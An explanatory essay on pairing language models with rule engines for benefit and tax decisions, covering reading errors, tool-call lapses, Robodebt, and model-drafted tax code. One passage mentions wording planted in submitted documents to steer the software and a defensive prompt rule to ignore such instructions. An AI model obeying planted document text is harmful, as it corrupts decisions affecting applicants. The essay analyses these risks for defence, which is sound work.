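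If the model and the checks had missed invoices independently, about 53 of the 300 and 98 of the 600 would have got past both. The actual numbers are far lower, so the two seem to miss different invoices. The design depends on this because it can't catch a payment that both wrongly release.

The drawback is that false alarms add up. If 100 of an office's 10,000 invoices were bad, holding 3.5% of the good ones would mean about 350 unnecessary reviews. A company can probably handle that many. For a benefits agency the problem is more basic, because the design assumes that a wrong stop does much less harm than a wrong release. Handschuh and colleagues advise against the design where the stricter outcome is harmful, and a family that waits a month for 192 may fall behind on its rent. An agency could still let either source send a file to a caseworker, as long as neither could refuse the benefit.

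### The model words the result

Once the engine has returned 192, a model can write the letter. This is half of Model as Translator. In the other half, the model turns a person's question into a request to the engine. If the model misunderstands the question, the engine may give a correct answer to a different one.

The pattern's basic check looks for the engine's decision word in the reply, so a letter telling the family that the benefit is "not granted" would pass a check for "granted". Handschuh and colleagues therefore suggest having the model also return the decision in a separate field, which a rule can compare exactly. A letter that granted 129 a month instead of 192 would still pass. The binding amount in the agency's records would remain 192, but the family would plan with 129.

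There are two stronger remedies. One is a Read-Back Check, in which a second reader sees only the letter and extracts the decision, amounts and dates, and rules compare these with the engine's result. The other is to add a second model. In one hackathon entry, a second model with 70 billion parameters cut the share of instructions whose meaning had changed from 4.6% to 0.2% of 2,078 instructions.

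In *Model Selects, Rules Write*, the model never sees the amount. It writes the words before and after a gap, and the rules insert the amount, 192. The rules reject any wording that contains a digit, though an amount written out in words would get through. A hackathon entry that generates civil-protection alerts used a weaker form, in which the model could see the facts but filled in a fixed structure. The official hazard term and all the facts appeared word for word in 99% of 120 alerts, compared with 45% when the same model translated freely. Handschuh and colleagues didn't rerun these figures either.

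### When the model does not answer

Model calls fail for ordinary reasons, such as a timeout or a reply that the host can't read. How a failure affects the household depends on the design.

| What the model does | If it gives no usable answer |
|---|---|
| Extracts facts | The payslip stays unread, with the reason on record, and the engine has no income to calculate from |
| Words the questions | The system asks the model once more, and a second unusable reply interrupts the interview |
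| Proposes an action | There is nothing to admit, so nothing happens |
| Comments on open cases | The file goes to the caseworker with a note that the assessment is missing |
| Gives a second verdict | The silence counts as "hold" |
| Writes the letter | The engine's result stands, but the system has no letter to send |

Handschuh and colleagues add a repair loop for replies that fail a check. The next request includes the faulty reply and a description of the fault, and the loop stops after a fixed number of attempts. For drafts of rules, it also stops if the same fault occurs twice in a row. The loop can't repair a reply that is plausible but wrong, because no check has failed.

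Under the "hold" in the fifth row, an outage at the model's provider would stop every payment. A designer can instead let the rules decide alone during an outage and record that the model was absent. This makes sense when holding every payment would do more harm than the cases the rules miss.

### Couplings that only look safe

The catalogue also lists five failure patterns that resemble sound designs closely enough to pass a review. Two concern biased testing and models that judge their own answers, and the other three affect how a case is decided.

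In Prose Policy, the rules exist only as sentences in a prompt or manual, and no one can tell from an answer which sentence the model followed. In *MANTRA* (2026), a set of benchmarks for agents that must follow written manuals, 76% of 10,895 failed checks involved required tool calls that the agent had not made. Agents tended to take an action that changes something without first doing the look-ups that the manual prescribes. In the household's case, this would mean closing the file without finding out about the son.

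A Decorative Check runs and records a result, but nothing depends on that result. For example, the log for the payslip might contain "quotation found: no" while the system still pays the benefit. Handschuh and colleagues recommend finding such checks by searching for recorded results that no later rule reads.

In a Silent Rule Override, code outside the rules changes an answer before the rules receive it. Handschuh and colleagues found an example in the code of a comparison system built for the hackathon. One function changed the judge's "yes" to "no" if the answer matched a pattern for vagueness, changed "unclear" to either "yes" or "no", and recorded "yes" when the model could not be reached. The rules received only the altered verdict, so an auditor reading the trace could not tell whether a verdict came from the model or from the correction. Writing the correction as a rule would make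 it visible in the trace.

### When the model calls the engine

In all these designs the rules call the model. Handschuh and colleagues chose this direction for accountability, and they note that in most published systems the model calls the rules. When the model is in control, a parent types a question, and the model decides to call a benefit calculator, fills in its fields, receives 192 and writes a reply. *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (2026) acknowledges that this suits open-ended tasks. The parents could ask what happens if their son moves back or the wage rises, and the model could run the engine for each possibility without anyone having planned the conversation.

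A model that calls the rule engine as a tool also controls whether the engine runs. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gave 19 models 750 tasks from finance, medicine, law and other fields, each of which needed a tool. The tool returned a value that contradicted what a model was likely to remember, so an answer from memory was easy to spot. Grok 4.3 did best and used the tool properly in 86.33% of tasks. It made no valid call in 11.80% and ignored the result in 1.74%. None of the 19 is among today's strongest models. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) found a similar weakness in the newer GPT-5.5, which often did not call a calculator on word problems where the call would have corrected its answer.

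Even when a model calls the engine, it may supply invented inputs. *System 1 agents* (2026) tested language-model agents and found that between 5.5% and 19.7% of calls contained at least one invented value, depending on the agent. A benefit calculator with a compulsory field for the son's absence can prompt this kind of error. If the model enters "yes" without having asked, the engine returns 192 and its trace shows no error.

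A model can also look up the right fact and then give an answer that ignores it. In *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026) had agents calculate what an Indian investor would receive from selling a fund. Tax rules require the fund to withhold tax if the investor lives abroad. In one arrangement, Gemini 3.1 Pro looked up the investor's non-resident status in all 15 runs, but in 14 it repeated a figure from a calculation tool that assumed residence in India. The researchers had picked this model because it failed in earlier trials, so the result shows how the error arises but not how common it is. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash looked up the status unprompted and were right in all 20 of their runs.

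Finally, the engine can produce a correct result that the language model then reports wrongly. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026), in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, tested this with a geochemistry simulator that always gives the same output for the same input. When the simulator's report came as a file, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did not open it in 42% to 60% of runs. They mostly relied on a second file they had requested, which gave the same values with more digits. They often cut digits off instead of rounding, as when a model saw 2.75065 and chose 2.750 over the correct 2.751. With the simulation held constant, delivering the report as a file lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 9.4 percentage points. When the instructions named the report as the authoritative source, the models went back to reading it, and they answered correctly in about 99% of the runs where they saw the correct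 value.

*LLM-as-Code* (2026) concludes from such lapses that loops, branches and sequences belong in program code, because only code can guarantee that a loop runs a given number of times. It is right about the guarantee, but results for the newer models in Yadav and colleagues' trials suggest that the lapses themselves may become rare. An agency can also prevent several of them while the model still conducts the conversation. The surrounding software can require a call to the engine before any answer about an amount, and can require each decisive fact as an input to that call. In Yadav and colleagues' trials, Gemini 3.1 Pro looked up the decisive fact in 10 of 10 runs when the tool required it as an input, compared with 1 of 10 when the tool's description only mentioned it.

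The most important safeguard is to let only the engine write to the payment record, and only from facts that a rule has accepted. A model that skips the engine may then give the parents bad advice or delay their case, but it can't pay them the wrong amount. If the model can enter the amount itself, the payment may differ from the engine's 192.

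## Which errors pass through a correct rule engine?

A rule engine guarantees that its result follows from its rules and from the facts it receives. Even if every rule matches the law, one false fact can make the result wrong. The household's wage of 1,180 arrives twice a month. Suppose the model reads this as "every two weeks". The phrases look interchangeable, but the first means 24 payments a year and the second means 26. The engine receives the wrong frequency and calculates:

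```
income = 1,180 × 26 ÷ 12 = 2,556.67
son is temporarily absent      so size is 3
2,556.67 ≤ 2,400 is false      so household does not qualify
```

The family gets a refusal instead of 192 a month. The trace looks correct, and someone would find the mistake only by checking the payslip.

The effect of a reading error depends on how close the income is to the limit. The family's income is 40 below the limit for three people. A reading that overstates it by 40 costs the family 12 a month, and one that overstates it by 41 costs them the whole 192. For a family that earns 3,500, a reading of 4,500 changes nothing, because the engine returns a refusal either way. Only an error that changes the outcome is material, so the share of wrong facts can differ widely from the share of wrong decisions.

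### Kinds of reading error

| Reading error | Example in the household's file | What the engine does |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | "Twice a month" becomes "every two weeks" | Refuses |
| Missing fact | The model overlooks the university's letter about the son | Refuses, if it treats missing facts as false |
| Wrong person or date | The model uses last year's payslip, which shows 1,050 | Awards 270 instead of 192 |
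| Judgement recorded as a fact | "Temporarily absent: yes", because the parents' letter says so | Awards 192, rightly or wrongly |
| Text that influences the model | A submitted document contains wording aimed at the software | Uses whatever value the wording led the model to report |

Software can easily check an answer's format, but a correctly formatted answer can still contain wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found that nearly all models could produce valid JSON, a common format for structured data, but the highest accuracy on values was 83.0% for text, 67.2% for images and 23.7% for audio. In one domain of *ExtractBench* (2026), which tests extraction from PDF files, 90% of outputs were valid but the pass rate was 12.5%. Both benchmarks date from early 2026, and newer models probably do better.

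A Dutch study shows that a rule engine handles a wrong date differently from a wrong judgement. Dutch law lets a bankruptcy trustee undo certain transactions that harmed creditors. Boven, Behnke and Graus (2026) wrote these rules by hand in Catala for *Machina Pauliana*, with help from an insolvency practitioner and a legal scholar. Language models supplied dates and true-or-false answers, including whether the debtor knew or ought to have known that the transaction would harm creditors.

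In one case, all three models answered that nobody had proved the debtor's knowledge, so the engine wrongly concluded that the transaction stood. The court had treated the knowledge as established because the other side had not disputed it sufficiently, but this was hard to infer from the description the models received. One of the models, Mistral Medium 3.5, also invoked a legal presumption of knowledge for transactions within a year before bankruptcy. The engine compared the dates of the transaction (2005) and the bankruptcy (2009) and did not apply the presumption, but the model's written explanation still relied on it.

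The engine could correct the second mistake because it received dates rather than the model's conclusion about them. The same approach would help with the payslip. If the model reports pay dates of 15 June, 30 June and 15 July, a rule can determine that the employer pays twice a month, because payments every two weeks would have fallen on 15 June, 29 June and 13 July.

No such calculation exists for an open-textured term. In another of the Dutch cases, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash cited the same precedent but reached opposite answers on whether the creditors had suffered harm. The engine received "true" from one and "false" from the other, with no sign that the point was arguable. With GPT-5.5, the system reached the same verdict as the court in 7 of 10 cases. Most of the 10 cases came from a journal that selects legally interesting judgments, so the system would probably do better on routine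 files. Boven and colleagues also point out that some of the differing answers were defensible.

Text in a document can also cause the model to make an error, and sometimes the writer intends this. *ABDA-NL* (2026), which combines a language model with an engine for legal-style arguments, uses a prompt that tells the model to ignore instructions inside documents. This is sensible, but a model may not follow its prompt every time. A rule that limits what each kind of document can establish offers firmer protection. If only a payslip or an employer's statement can establish a wage, nothing in the applicant's own letter can change the wage, however the model interprets it. The rule doesn't help if the misleading text is in the payslip.

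### A hundred tax cases with correct rules

Jurayj and colleagues measured how many errors remain when the rules are right. They used SARA, a dataset that includes handwritten Prolog translations of its tax statutes and all its cases. From these translations, the engine calculates the correct tax for all hundred cases. So if a model translates the facts instead and the result is wrong, the error is in the model's translation.

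The translation follows a fixed scheme of 61 event types. For example, "Alice earned 50,000 in 2017" becomes an income event with a recipient, an amount and a date. For each new case, a small model ranks the other 99 cases by how similar their logic is. The main model's prompt includes the five closest cases with their hand-written translations, and the model translates the new case in the same style. The engine loads the statutes and runs the translated case. If the program fails or takes more than ten seconds, the system abstains and leaves the case to an expert. An answer counts as right only if it matches the true tax to the nearest dollar.

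Jurayj and colleagues also put a price on each outcome, based on US tax penalties. The examples assume a true tax of $14,000.

| Outcome | Cost | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tax too high | The whole excess | $14,300 costs $300 |
| Tax too low by more than $5,000 and more than 10% of the true tax | 20% of the shortfall | $8,000 costs $1,200 |
| Tax too low by less than that | Nothing | $10,000 costs nothing |
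| Abstention | $270 | An expert prepares the return |

The average American spends $270 on filing taxes, according to the US tax authority. The break-even price is the average cost over all cases, the least a company could charge if it paid for its own errors and for the expert. This price leaves out the cost of running the model, which was under $1 per question, and the work of translating the statutes.

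| Model and condition for accepting an answer | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, one translation | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |
| GPT-5, two translations give the same tax | 84 | 6 | 10 | $29.28 |
| GPT-4.1, one translation | 87 | 8 | 5 | $247.99 |
| GPT-4.1, two translations give the same tax | 81 | 5 | 14 | $40.08 |
| GPT-4.1, translation matches the model's own calculation | 47 | 0 | 53 | $143.10 |

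The paper's discussion gives a price of $15.78 for the system that requires two matching answers, but its table gives $29.28, which fits the formula. Five abstentions in a hundred cases add $13.50 to the average and ten add $27.00, which leaves $2.28 for errors in both GPT-5 rows. The second translation therefore removed three wrong answers that cost nothing under the formula, presumably small shortfalls, but did not remove the expensive errors.

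For GPT-4.1, the same condition cut the cost of errors from $234.49 per case to $2.28, although it removed only three wrong answers. With a single translation, GPT-4.1 gave one more right answer than GPT-5, but its break-even price was nearly sixteen times as high because a few of its errors were very large. With only a hundred cases, one such error can dominate the average, and the 90% margin of error on the $247.99 figure is about $342 either way.

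The prices also reflect one country's tax penalties. A benefits agency that used them would assign no cost to many errors, while a wrong refusal costs the household 192 every month. The agency would have to set its own prices before deciding how many cases to send to a caseworker.

*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena et al., 2026) examines errors in the hardest SARA cases, where models had to write the rules as well as the facts. In tax calculations that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed on every attempt, despite seeing worked examples, 42% of the errors were wrong facts under the right rule, such as a wrong filing status or dependant, 31% were wrong rules, 22% were numerical errors and 6% were programming bugs. An engine with correct rules would remove most of the errors in rules, arithmetic and code, but it would still calculate with the wrong filing status. For questions about US housing law, however,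 over 93% of the errors were wrong rules.

### Newer models and changed numbers

The models that Jurayj and colleagues tested are now old. SARA has also been public since 2020, so newer models may have seen its cases in training (contamination). *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such exposure inflates the scores.

The researchers first gave the models a quiz. Each question contained an original SARA case, three versions with a few words replaced by synonyms, and the option "none of these". A model that has never seen the dataset should be unable to tell which version is the original. Models tend to choose certain positions in a list, so the researchers placed the original in positions that the model rarely chose, and corrected for guessing with the formula (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected). A score of 0% means that the model chose the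 original no more often than this tendency would predict, and 100% means that it always chose the original. Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90.5%, GPT-5.2 at least 67.1% and GPT-4.1 at least 30.8%.

Models with high quiz scores also tended to do well when they answered the tax questions alone. This doesn't prove that memory caused the good results, so Kordjamshidi and colleagues changed the numbers in the statutes, the cases, or both. They made the same changes in the Prolog versions to get the new correct answers. The table shows the percentage of tax amounts that five of the twelve models got exactly right.

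| Model | Alone, original | Alone, both changed | With engine, original | With engine, both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 | 74 | 83 | 89 |
| GPT-5.1 | 82 | 66 | 83 | 77 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73 | 62 | 88 | 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70 | 54 | 83 | 84 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81 | 73 | 88 | 81 |

All five models did worse alone once the numbers changed, which suggests that memory had inflated their original scores. Kordjamshidi and colleagues describe the combined system as comparatively stable. On average it is, but Gemini 3 Pro lost 7 points with the engine and 8 without it, and o4-mini fell from 85% to 70% with the engine. An engine processes the new numbers as easily as the old ones, so these losses must come from translating the facts. The models may also have partly memorised SARA's published translations. With about a hundred cases, differences of a few points may be chance.

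The last column shows the results with correct rules, where the system still failed to give the right amount in 11% to 23% of cases. Dou and colleagues report that the case descriptions average fewer than 90 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph. A real file is much longer and may contradict itself. Today's strongest models would presumably make fewer mistakes on the short cases, but they were not among the twelve.

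All twelve models did better without the engine on yes-or-no questions that needed no arithmetic, such as whether someone counts as a dependant. Gemini 3 Pro was right in 92% of cases alone and 80% with the engine. The engine has little to add on these questions, and translating each case for it can lose or distort a fact. This supports the view that strong models need an engine less, at least for this kind of question.

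In their review of earlier work, Kordjamshidi and colleagues report that the GPT-5 system gave only 50 right answers and 2 wrong ones, and conclude that the engine had not increased the number of right answers. Those figures come from a stricter setting, which accepted an answer only if two different kinds of translation agreed. With hand-translated statutes and a single translation of the facts, GPT-5 was right in 86 cases, compared with 76 when it calculated the tax on its own.

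### Quotations and closed lists

The simplest checks compare the model's reading with the source document. The St. Gallen host program can test whether the model's quotation appears in the document and whether the reported value appears in the quotation. The second test would catch the misread payslip if the model returned "every two weeks" with the quotation "twice a month".

But payslips often use other words. One might show "semi-monthly" or only the dates, and the test would then reject a correct reading of "twice a month". The strict quotation rule similarly lowered the small model's score in the St. Gallen tests, and Handschuh and colleagues conclude that the rule must suit the model's ability to quote. The score alone doesn't show which system is safer, because an office can look up a rejected value, but a wrong value that the rule accepts may go unnoticed.

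A closed list restricts the answer to permitted values, such as "weekly", "every two weeks", "twice a month" and "monthly". It keeps out answers that the engine can't use, but it doesn't prevent this error, because the wrong answer is also a permitted value. The list should also include "not stated", or the model will have to choose a frequency even when the payslip doesn't give one.

Rules can also compare figures within a document. Suppose the payslip for the end of June shows total pay since January of 14,160. Dividing that by the 1,180 paid each time gives 12 payments, which fits someone paid twice a month. Someone paid every two weeks would normally have had 13 payments, or 15,340. This check catches a wrong pay frequency even if the payslip never states the frequency, as long as the model reads the total correctly and the wage hasn't changed.

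None of these checks finds a fact that the model never reported, because there is no quotation or value to test. This matters most for questions about many documents. In the St. Gallen study of 100 agreements in 376 documents, the model alone produced no exact and complete list in six attempts. When the model extracted facts and the rules compiled the lists, all ten answers were right. The rules also checked for completeness, and no answer was wrong without a warning. A benefits agency that checks only the facts it received would not notice a missing one, but it could add a completeness check by listing what each file must contain. If the scheme needs evidence about every child over 18, the engine can then report that it has none for the son.

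### A second reading

Another check is to read the document twice and send the case to a person if the readings disagree. With three or more readings, Handschuh and colleagues also let the rule accept the majority reading, as long as it records the count.

The check depends on the two translations containing different mistakes. GPT-5 got 9 of the 100 tax cases wrong with one translation, and six wrong answers still passed the check that compared two. If the translations had failed independently, both would have been wrong in fewer than one case in a hundred, and they would have produced the same wrong answer even less often. Both came from the same model with the same prompt, so whatever misled the first probably misled the second. For the same reason, the catalogue warns against a related design in which a model judges its own answer.

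Using different models has limited benefit because they often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%, but the vote gave no way to identify which one. Some of this agreement comes from the format, which offers only a few wrong options. A model can misread an amount on a payslip in many ways, so two models are less likely to agree on the same false number. Payment frequency is closer to multiple choice because it has only a few possible values.

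*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong, so an agency that picks the two best models may get less protection than their scores suggest. But *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that this overlap varies greatly between pairs of models. In repeated answers to difficult science questions, when at least one of two models was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer in 46.5% of comparisons for one pair and 2.1% for another. An agency can measure the overlap in errors on its own past files before choosing a second model.

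Using two different methods can also make errors less likely to coincide. GPT-4.1 made no mistakes in the 47 tax cases where its translation and its own calculation gave the same result. Another 53 cases ended in abstention, which might be acceptable for very large claims but would leave a benefits office with more than half its files undecided.

An agency can avoid some of these abstentions by comparing outcomes instead of facts, as Jurayj and colleagues do. If one reading is "twice a month" and the other is "every two weeks", the engine can calculate the case both ways. For this household the results are 192 and a refusal, so someone has to look at the payslip. If each payment were 1,500, both readings would put the income above the limit, so the disagreement wouldn't change the result.

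### Payroll records and the applicant

Anything unclear or wrong in a payslip affects both readings of it, but not a separate payroll record from the employer or the tax authority. If that record shows annual pay of 28,320, the monthly income is 2,360, and a rule can compare this with the model's 2,556.67. The agency has to allow for some difference, since overtime and pay rises are common. The misread income is 8.3% too high, so a 5% tolerance would catch the error and a 10% tolerance would let it through.

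Such a record can also be out of date or belong to someone with a similar name. If the agency considers it more reliable than the payslip, the engine could use the record directly and check it against the model's reading. A population register might show an address in another city for the son. That would confirm he has moved, but deciding whether he is "temporarily absent" would still require judgement.

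The parents know how often the wage arrives, so the agency could also show them the facts before the engine decides, as Chalkidis and colleagues do in their Danish prototype. The wording of the payslip fact matters, because parents who see "monthly income: 2,556.67" may assume that the agency has its own way of calculating income. They would recognise "Your employer pays you 1,180 every two weeks" as wrong much more easily.

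This check works best for people who are used to dealing with offices. Chalkidis and colleagues note that forms are a particular burden for people with limited administrative literacy, and a list of facts to confirm is also a kind of form. The check also works better for errors that lead to a refusal than for errors that lead to an overpayment. Parents who are refused have every reason to look for the mistake, but if the model had read 1,180 as the whole monthly income, they would see an award of 546 and might not question it until the agency asked for the money back.

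## Who ensures that the encoded rules say what the law says?

Even with the right facts, a rule engine repeats an encoding error in every case that reaches the faulty rule. A caseworker who misunderstands a rule affects only their own files, and a colleague who decides similar files differently may notice the mistake. The engine's results are consistent with each other, so none looks odd.

Suppose the invented benefit scheme tests income month by month, but the agency has only annual tax records, and its programmers divide them by 12. For the household with the steady wage this changes nothing, because 28,320 ÷ 12 is 2,360. Another family of three has no income from January to June and correctly receives 900 a month. In July a parent finds a job that pays 4,720 a month, and the family stops claiming. Its income for the year is also 28,320, so the engine calculates:

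```
income = 28,320 ÷ 12 = 2,360 in every month
benefit due, January to June = 192 a month
overpaid = (900 − 192) × 6 = 4,248
```

The family owes nothing. The annual income is correct and so is the arithmetic, but the trace documents a debt of 4,248.

### Australia's averaged incomes

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, had this flaw. The Department of Human Services designed it to recover supposed welfare overpayments going back to 2010–11. The scheme compared people's reported incomes with tax office data and relied heavily on averaging. An official inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, found in 2023 that averaging as the scheme used it was neither accurate nor lawful.

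Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, explains in The Conversation that averaging assumes stable earnings throughout a year. That assumption is unlikely to hold for people without standard full-time hours, especially students, whose academic year doesn't coincide with the tax year. He also found averaging inconsistent with the social security policies of every government since the 1980s.

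Sources differ on how many people were affected. Mortgage Business reports that the government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. According to The New Daily (2023), it recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people. The Prime Minister of Australia's government statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

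People who received debt notices found the fault early, but each successful appeal corrected one debt and left the rule in place for everyone else. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous individual appeals, yet the scheme continued until 2019, when the Federal Court ruled it unlawful.

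Robodebt's designers intended it to average incomes, so the software would have passed a test against its design. Only comparing the design with the law could have revealed the error, and some officials seem to have made that comparison. The New Daily reports that the inquiry heard evidence that bureaucrats ignored serious questions and advice about the scheme's legality. A legal check is therefore of little use unless the person who makes it can stop the launch.

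### Care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for home care for disabled and elderly people through Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, received 56 hours of care a week based on a nurse's assessment. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says it began calculating hours with a new method and a computerised questionnaire in January 2016. Ledgerwood's hours fell to 32, although his condition had not changed (Brown, Richardson and colleagues, 2020, *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations*).

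The Markup (2020) reports that the vendor had mistakenly failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy in the code, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people. But about 4,000 of the 8,000 people in the programme faced cuts, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the plaintiffs' lawyer. The coding errors can therefore explain only some of the cuts, and the rest presumably came from the formula working as its designers had planned.

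Advocates discovered the miscoding only during a lawsuit, and the early rulings concerned the department's explanations and public notice rather than the miscoding. Davis reports in *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* that Ledgerwood won his administrative appeal because the department had not adequately explained the reduction. A federal judge reached the same conclusion about Ethel Jacobs, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whose hours the department had tried to cut from 46 to 35. In May 2018 a state court barred the department from using the method for anyone until it had properly adopted the rule, because its public notice had not described how significant the change was.

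The plaintiffs' lawyer, Kevin De Liban, told Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that the state had not projected how large the cuts would be. Before launch, it could have run existing recipients' assessments through the software and compared the results with their current hours. The comparison would have shown the size of the cuts, and breaking it down by diagnosis might have exposed the miscoding.

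### Models that draft the rules

Encoding rules by hand is slow and expensive, which leaves less time for checking. The US government's tax-filing software, Direct File, took more than two years and $16 million to build. A language model can draft the same kind of code in minutes, so several groups have tested how good the drafts are.

Between June 2024 and February 2025, researchers at Georgetown University ran early experiments with language models on the rules for SNAP and Medicaid in seven US states, described in the Digital Benefits Network's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025). In one experiment, GPT-4o and two web chatbots answered questions about eligibility. When asked for all of a programme's criteria at once, they averaged 4.5 out of 5 for relevance but only 2.0 for completeness. In the other experiments, GPT-4o summarised policy documents, filled in rule templates from them and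 wrote eligibility code. The researchers concluded that models could support encoding, but that policies with complex logic still required outside documents and human review. The models are now several generations old, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law and Order*, had much stronger models encode 26 US federal and state tax forms. They chose forms because a form already divides the calculation into cells, and its instructions describe how to fill in each one. The method has five steps:

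1. A program extracts every cell from the form. Each becomes an empty function, which has a name and a list of inputs but no calculation yet.
2. A model reads the form and its instructions and writes the calculation for each function.
3. The resulting program runs on worked examples from OpenTaxSolver, a free tax package, which supply the expected value of every cell.
4. If a cell's value differs from the expected one, the model rewrites that cell's function. The program runs again, for up to 20 rounds.
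5. The researchers freeze the program and test it once on returns from TaxCalcBench. Accountants wrote these returns independently, and they play no part in the drafting or repair.

Comparing cells makes errors easier to locate. If a program wrongly refuses the household's benefit, the refusal alone doesn't show which rule is at fault, but the programmer knows where to look if the cell for monthly income contains 2,556.67 instead of 2,360. This matters more on a tax form, where one value can depend on a chain of up to 30 calculations.

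Han and colleagues compared the method with several simpler ones. In direct translation, the model writes the program once, with no later repair. In self-debugging, the model receives its program's results on the worked examples and revises the program as a whole. The table gives the percentage of returns for tax year 2025 in which every cell was correct.

| Model | Alone | Alone, with web search | Direct translation | Self-debugging | Cell-by-cell repair |
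|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38 | 66 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40 | 64 | 52.5 | 95 | 85 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40 | 48 | 55 | 92.5 | 72.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 6 | not given | 62.5 | 95 | 85 |
| GPT-5.5 (medium effort) | not given | not given | 17.5 | 37.5 | 95 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | not given | not given | 27.5 | 75 | 75 |

A single wrong cell makes a whole return count as wrong, so GPT-6's 38% is not directly comparable with the 95% that a GPT-6 model reached on PolicyBench. GPT-6 got 83.2% of cells right without help. Writing the rules as a program evidently helped it a great deal, even before any repair.

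Cell-by-cell repair helped GPT-5.5 a lot, but self-debugging did as well for GPT-6 and better for both Claude models and Kimi K3. Han and colleagues suggest that developers have already optimised the Claude models for debugging whole programs. Asking a strong model to revise its work can also make the work worse. On forms for tax year 2024, GPT-6 got every return right with direct translation but only 86.3% with self-debugging.

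The 2024 forms also show that one encoding error can make many returns wrong. After cell-by-cell repair, GPT-5.5's program got 91.4% of cells right but only 35.3% of returns. The main cause was an error in the function for line 35a, which calculates the refund, so every return that included a refund was wrong.

### What 51 correct returns leave open

The paper describes a test set of 51 returns, but the 2025 percentages fit 40 returns for the encoded programs and 50 for the models alone. GPT-6's perfect scores are impressive in either case. But even 51 correct returns out of 51 are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%, and that limit applies in practice only if the test returns are typical of those the program will receive.

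A second limitation is that a test checks only the branches it runs, meaning the paths the program takes for the facts in that test. The household scheme has one branch for two members and another for three. If every test family has three members, the program can have the wrong limit for two and still pass. The worked examples that Han and colleagues used for repair, at most two per form, ran more than 93% of the cells but only 44% of the branches. The final test returns ran about 73% of the branches. The rest are likely to concern unusual circumstances, and an error in one would affect everyone in those circumstances.

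A proof can cover all inputs. The programs are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can also check mathematical proofs. Han and colleagues drew 50 cells at random and compared Claude Opus 5.5's function for each with a reference version. An AI coding agent tried either to prove that the two always give the same result or to find an input for which they differ. It proved 43 pairs equal and found differences in the other seven. Opus was wrong in six of these, and the reference version was wrong in the seventh, where it gave certain widowed taxpayers $400,000 instead of the $200,000 specified in the instructions.

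One of Opus's mistakes was in a Virginia form that grants an exemption for a spouse aged 65 or over. The function looked for a field called "SpouseDOB", but the field's name was "SpouseDOB:", with a colon, so it never found the date of birth and never granted the exemption. Opus's repaired programs got more than 96% of cells right in the tests, while the proofs showed that 12% of the sampled functions were wrong for at least one input. The sample is small and may not come from the same drafts, but one would expect a gap in this direction when tests miss rare circumstances.

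Even a complete set of proofs would only show that a program matches the reference or the form's instructions. The instructions have less legal authority than the statute behind them. Han and colleagues chose the instructions partly because someone at the tax authority has already done most of the interpreting. Any mistake in that interpretation will also be in the program.

### Finding one wrong sign

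Different checks find different errors. Suppose a programmer encoding the household scheme writes that a family of three qualifies if its income is below 2,400, when the wording in the law is "at most 2,400". The mistake affects only families of three with an income of exactly 2,400, and each loses 180 a month.

A lawyer who reads the code next to the legal text can spot this if the code is readable. Merigoux and colleagues designed Catala for this kind of reading. The Digital Benefits Network similarly proposes showing reviewers the legislation, a plain-language version of the logic and the code together. This review is the only check discussed here that starts from the law, so an agency shouldn't drop it when models draft the code. But reviewers get tired, and the tax program that Han and colleagues generated has more than 10,000 lines. A lawyer will probably need to concentrate on the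 interpretive choices and leave checking the signs to software.

Regression cases are cases with known correct results that the agency reruns after every change. They catch the wrong sign only if one of the cases is a family with an income of exactly 2,400. Handschuh and colleagues used cases of this kind to check rules that a model had drafted from one policy sentence, "Claims above 500 francs need a receipt". A checker tested each rule on six cases the model couldn't see and returned a message if something was wrong. All five runs ended with a rule that passed every case, three at the first attempt and two after the model had corrected a punctuation error.

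The wording of the checker's message affected how often the model repaired its drafts. Given the same faulty drafts, the model repaired 5 of 10 at the first request when the message was "expected ';'", and 10 of 10 when the message explained which punctuation mark to use where. In a larger set of 36 drafts for 12 policies, messages that named the remedy raised successful repairs within two attempts from 8 of 15 to 14 of 15. The samples are small, the policies are short, and the results mostly concern whether a draft is well formed. Handschuh and colleagues acknowledge that a draft can pass every case and still be wrong where no case covers it. For example, if none of the six claims were for exactly 500 francs, a rule for "500 or more" would pass as well. In their design, a passing draft is therefore only a recommendation, and a person decides whether to adopt it.

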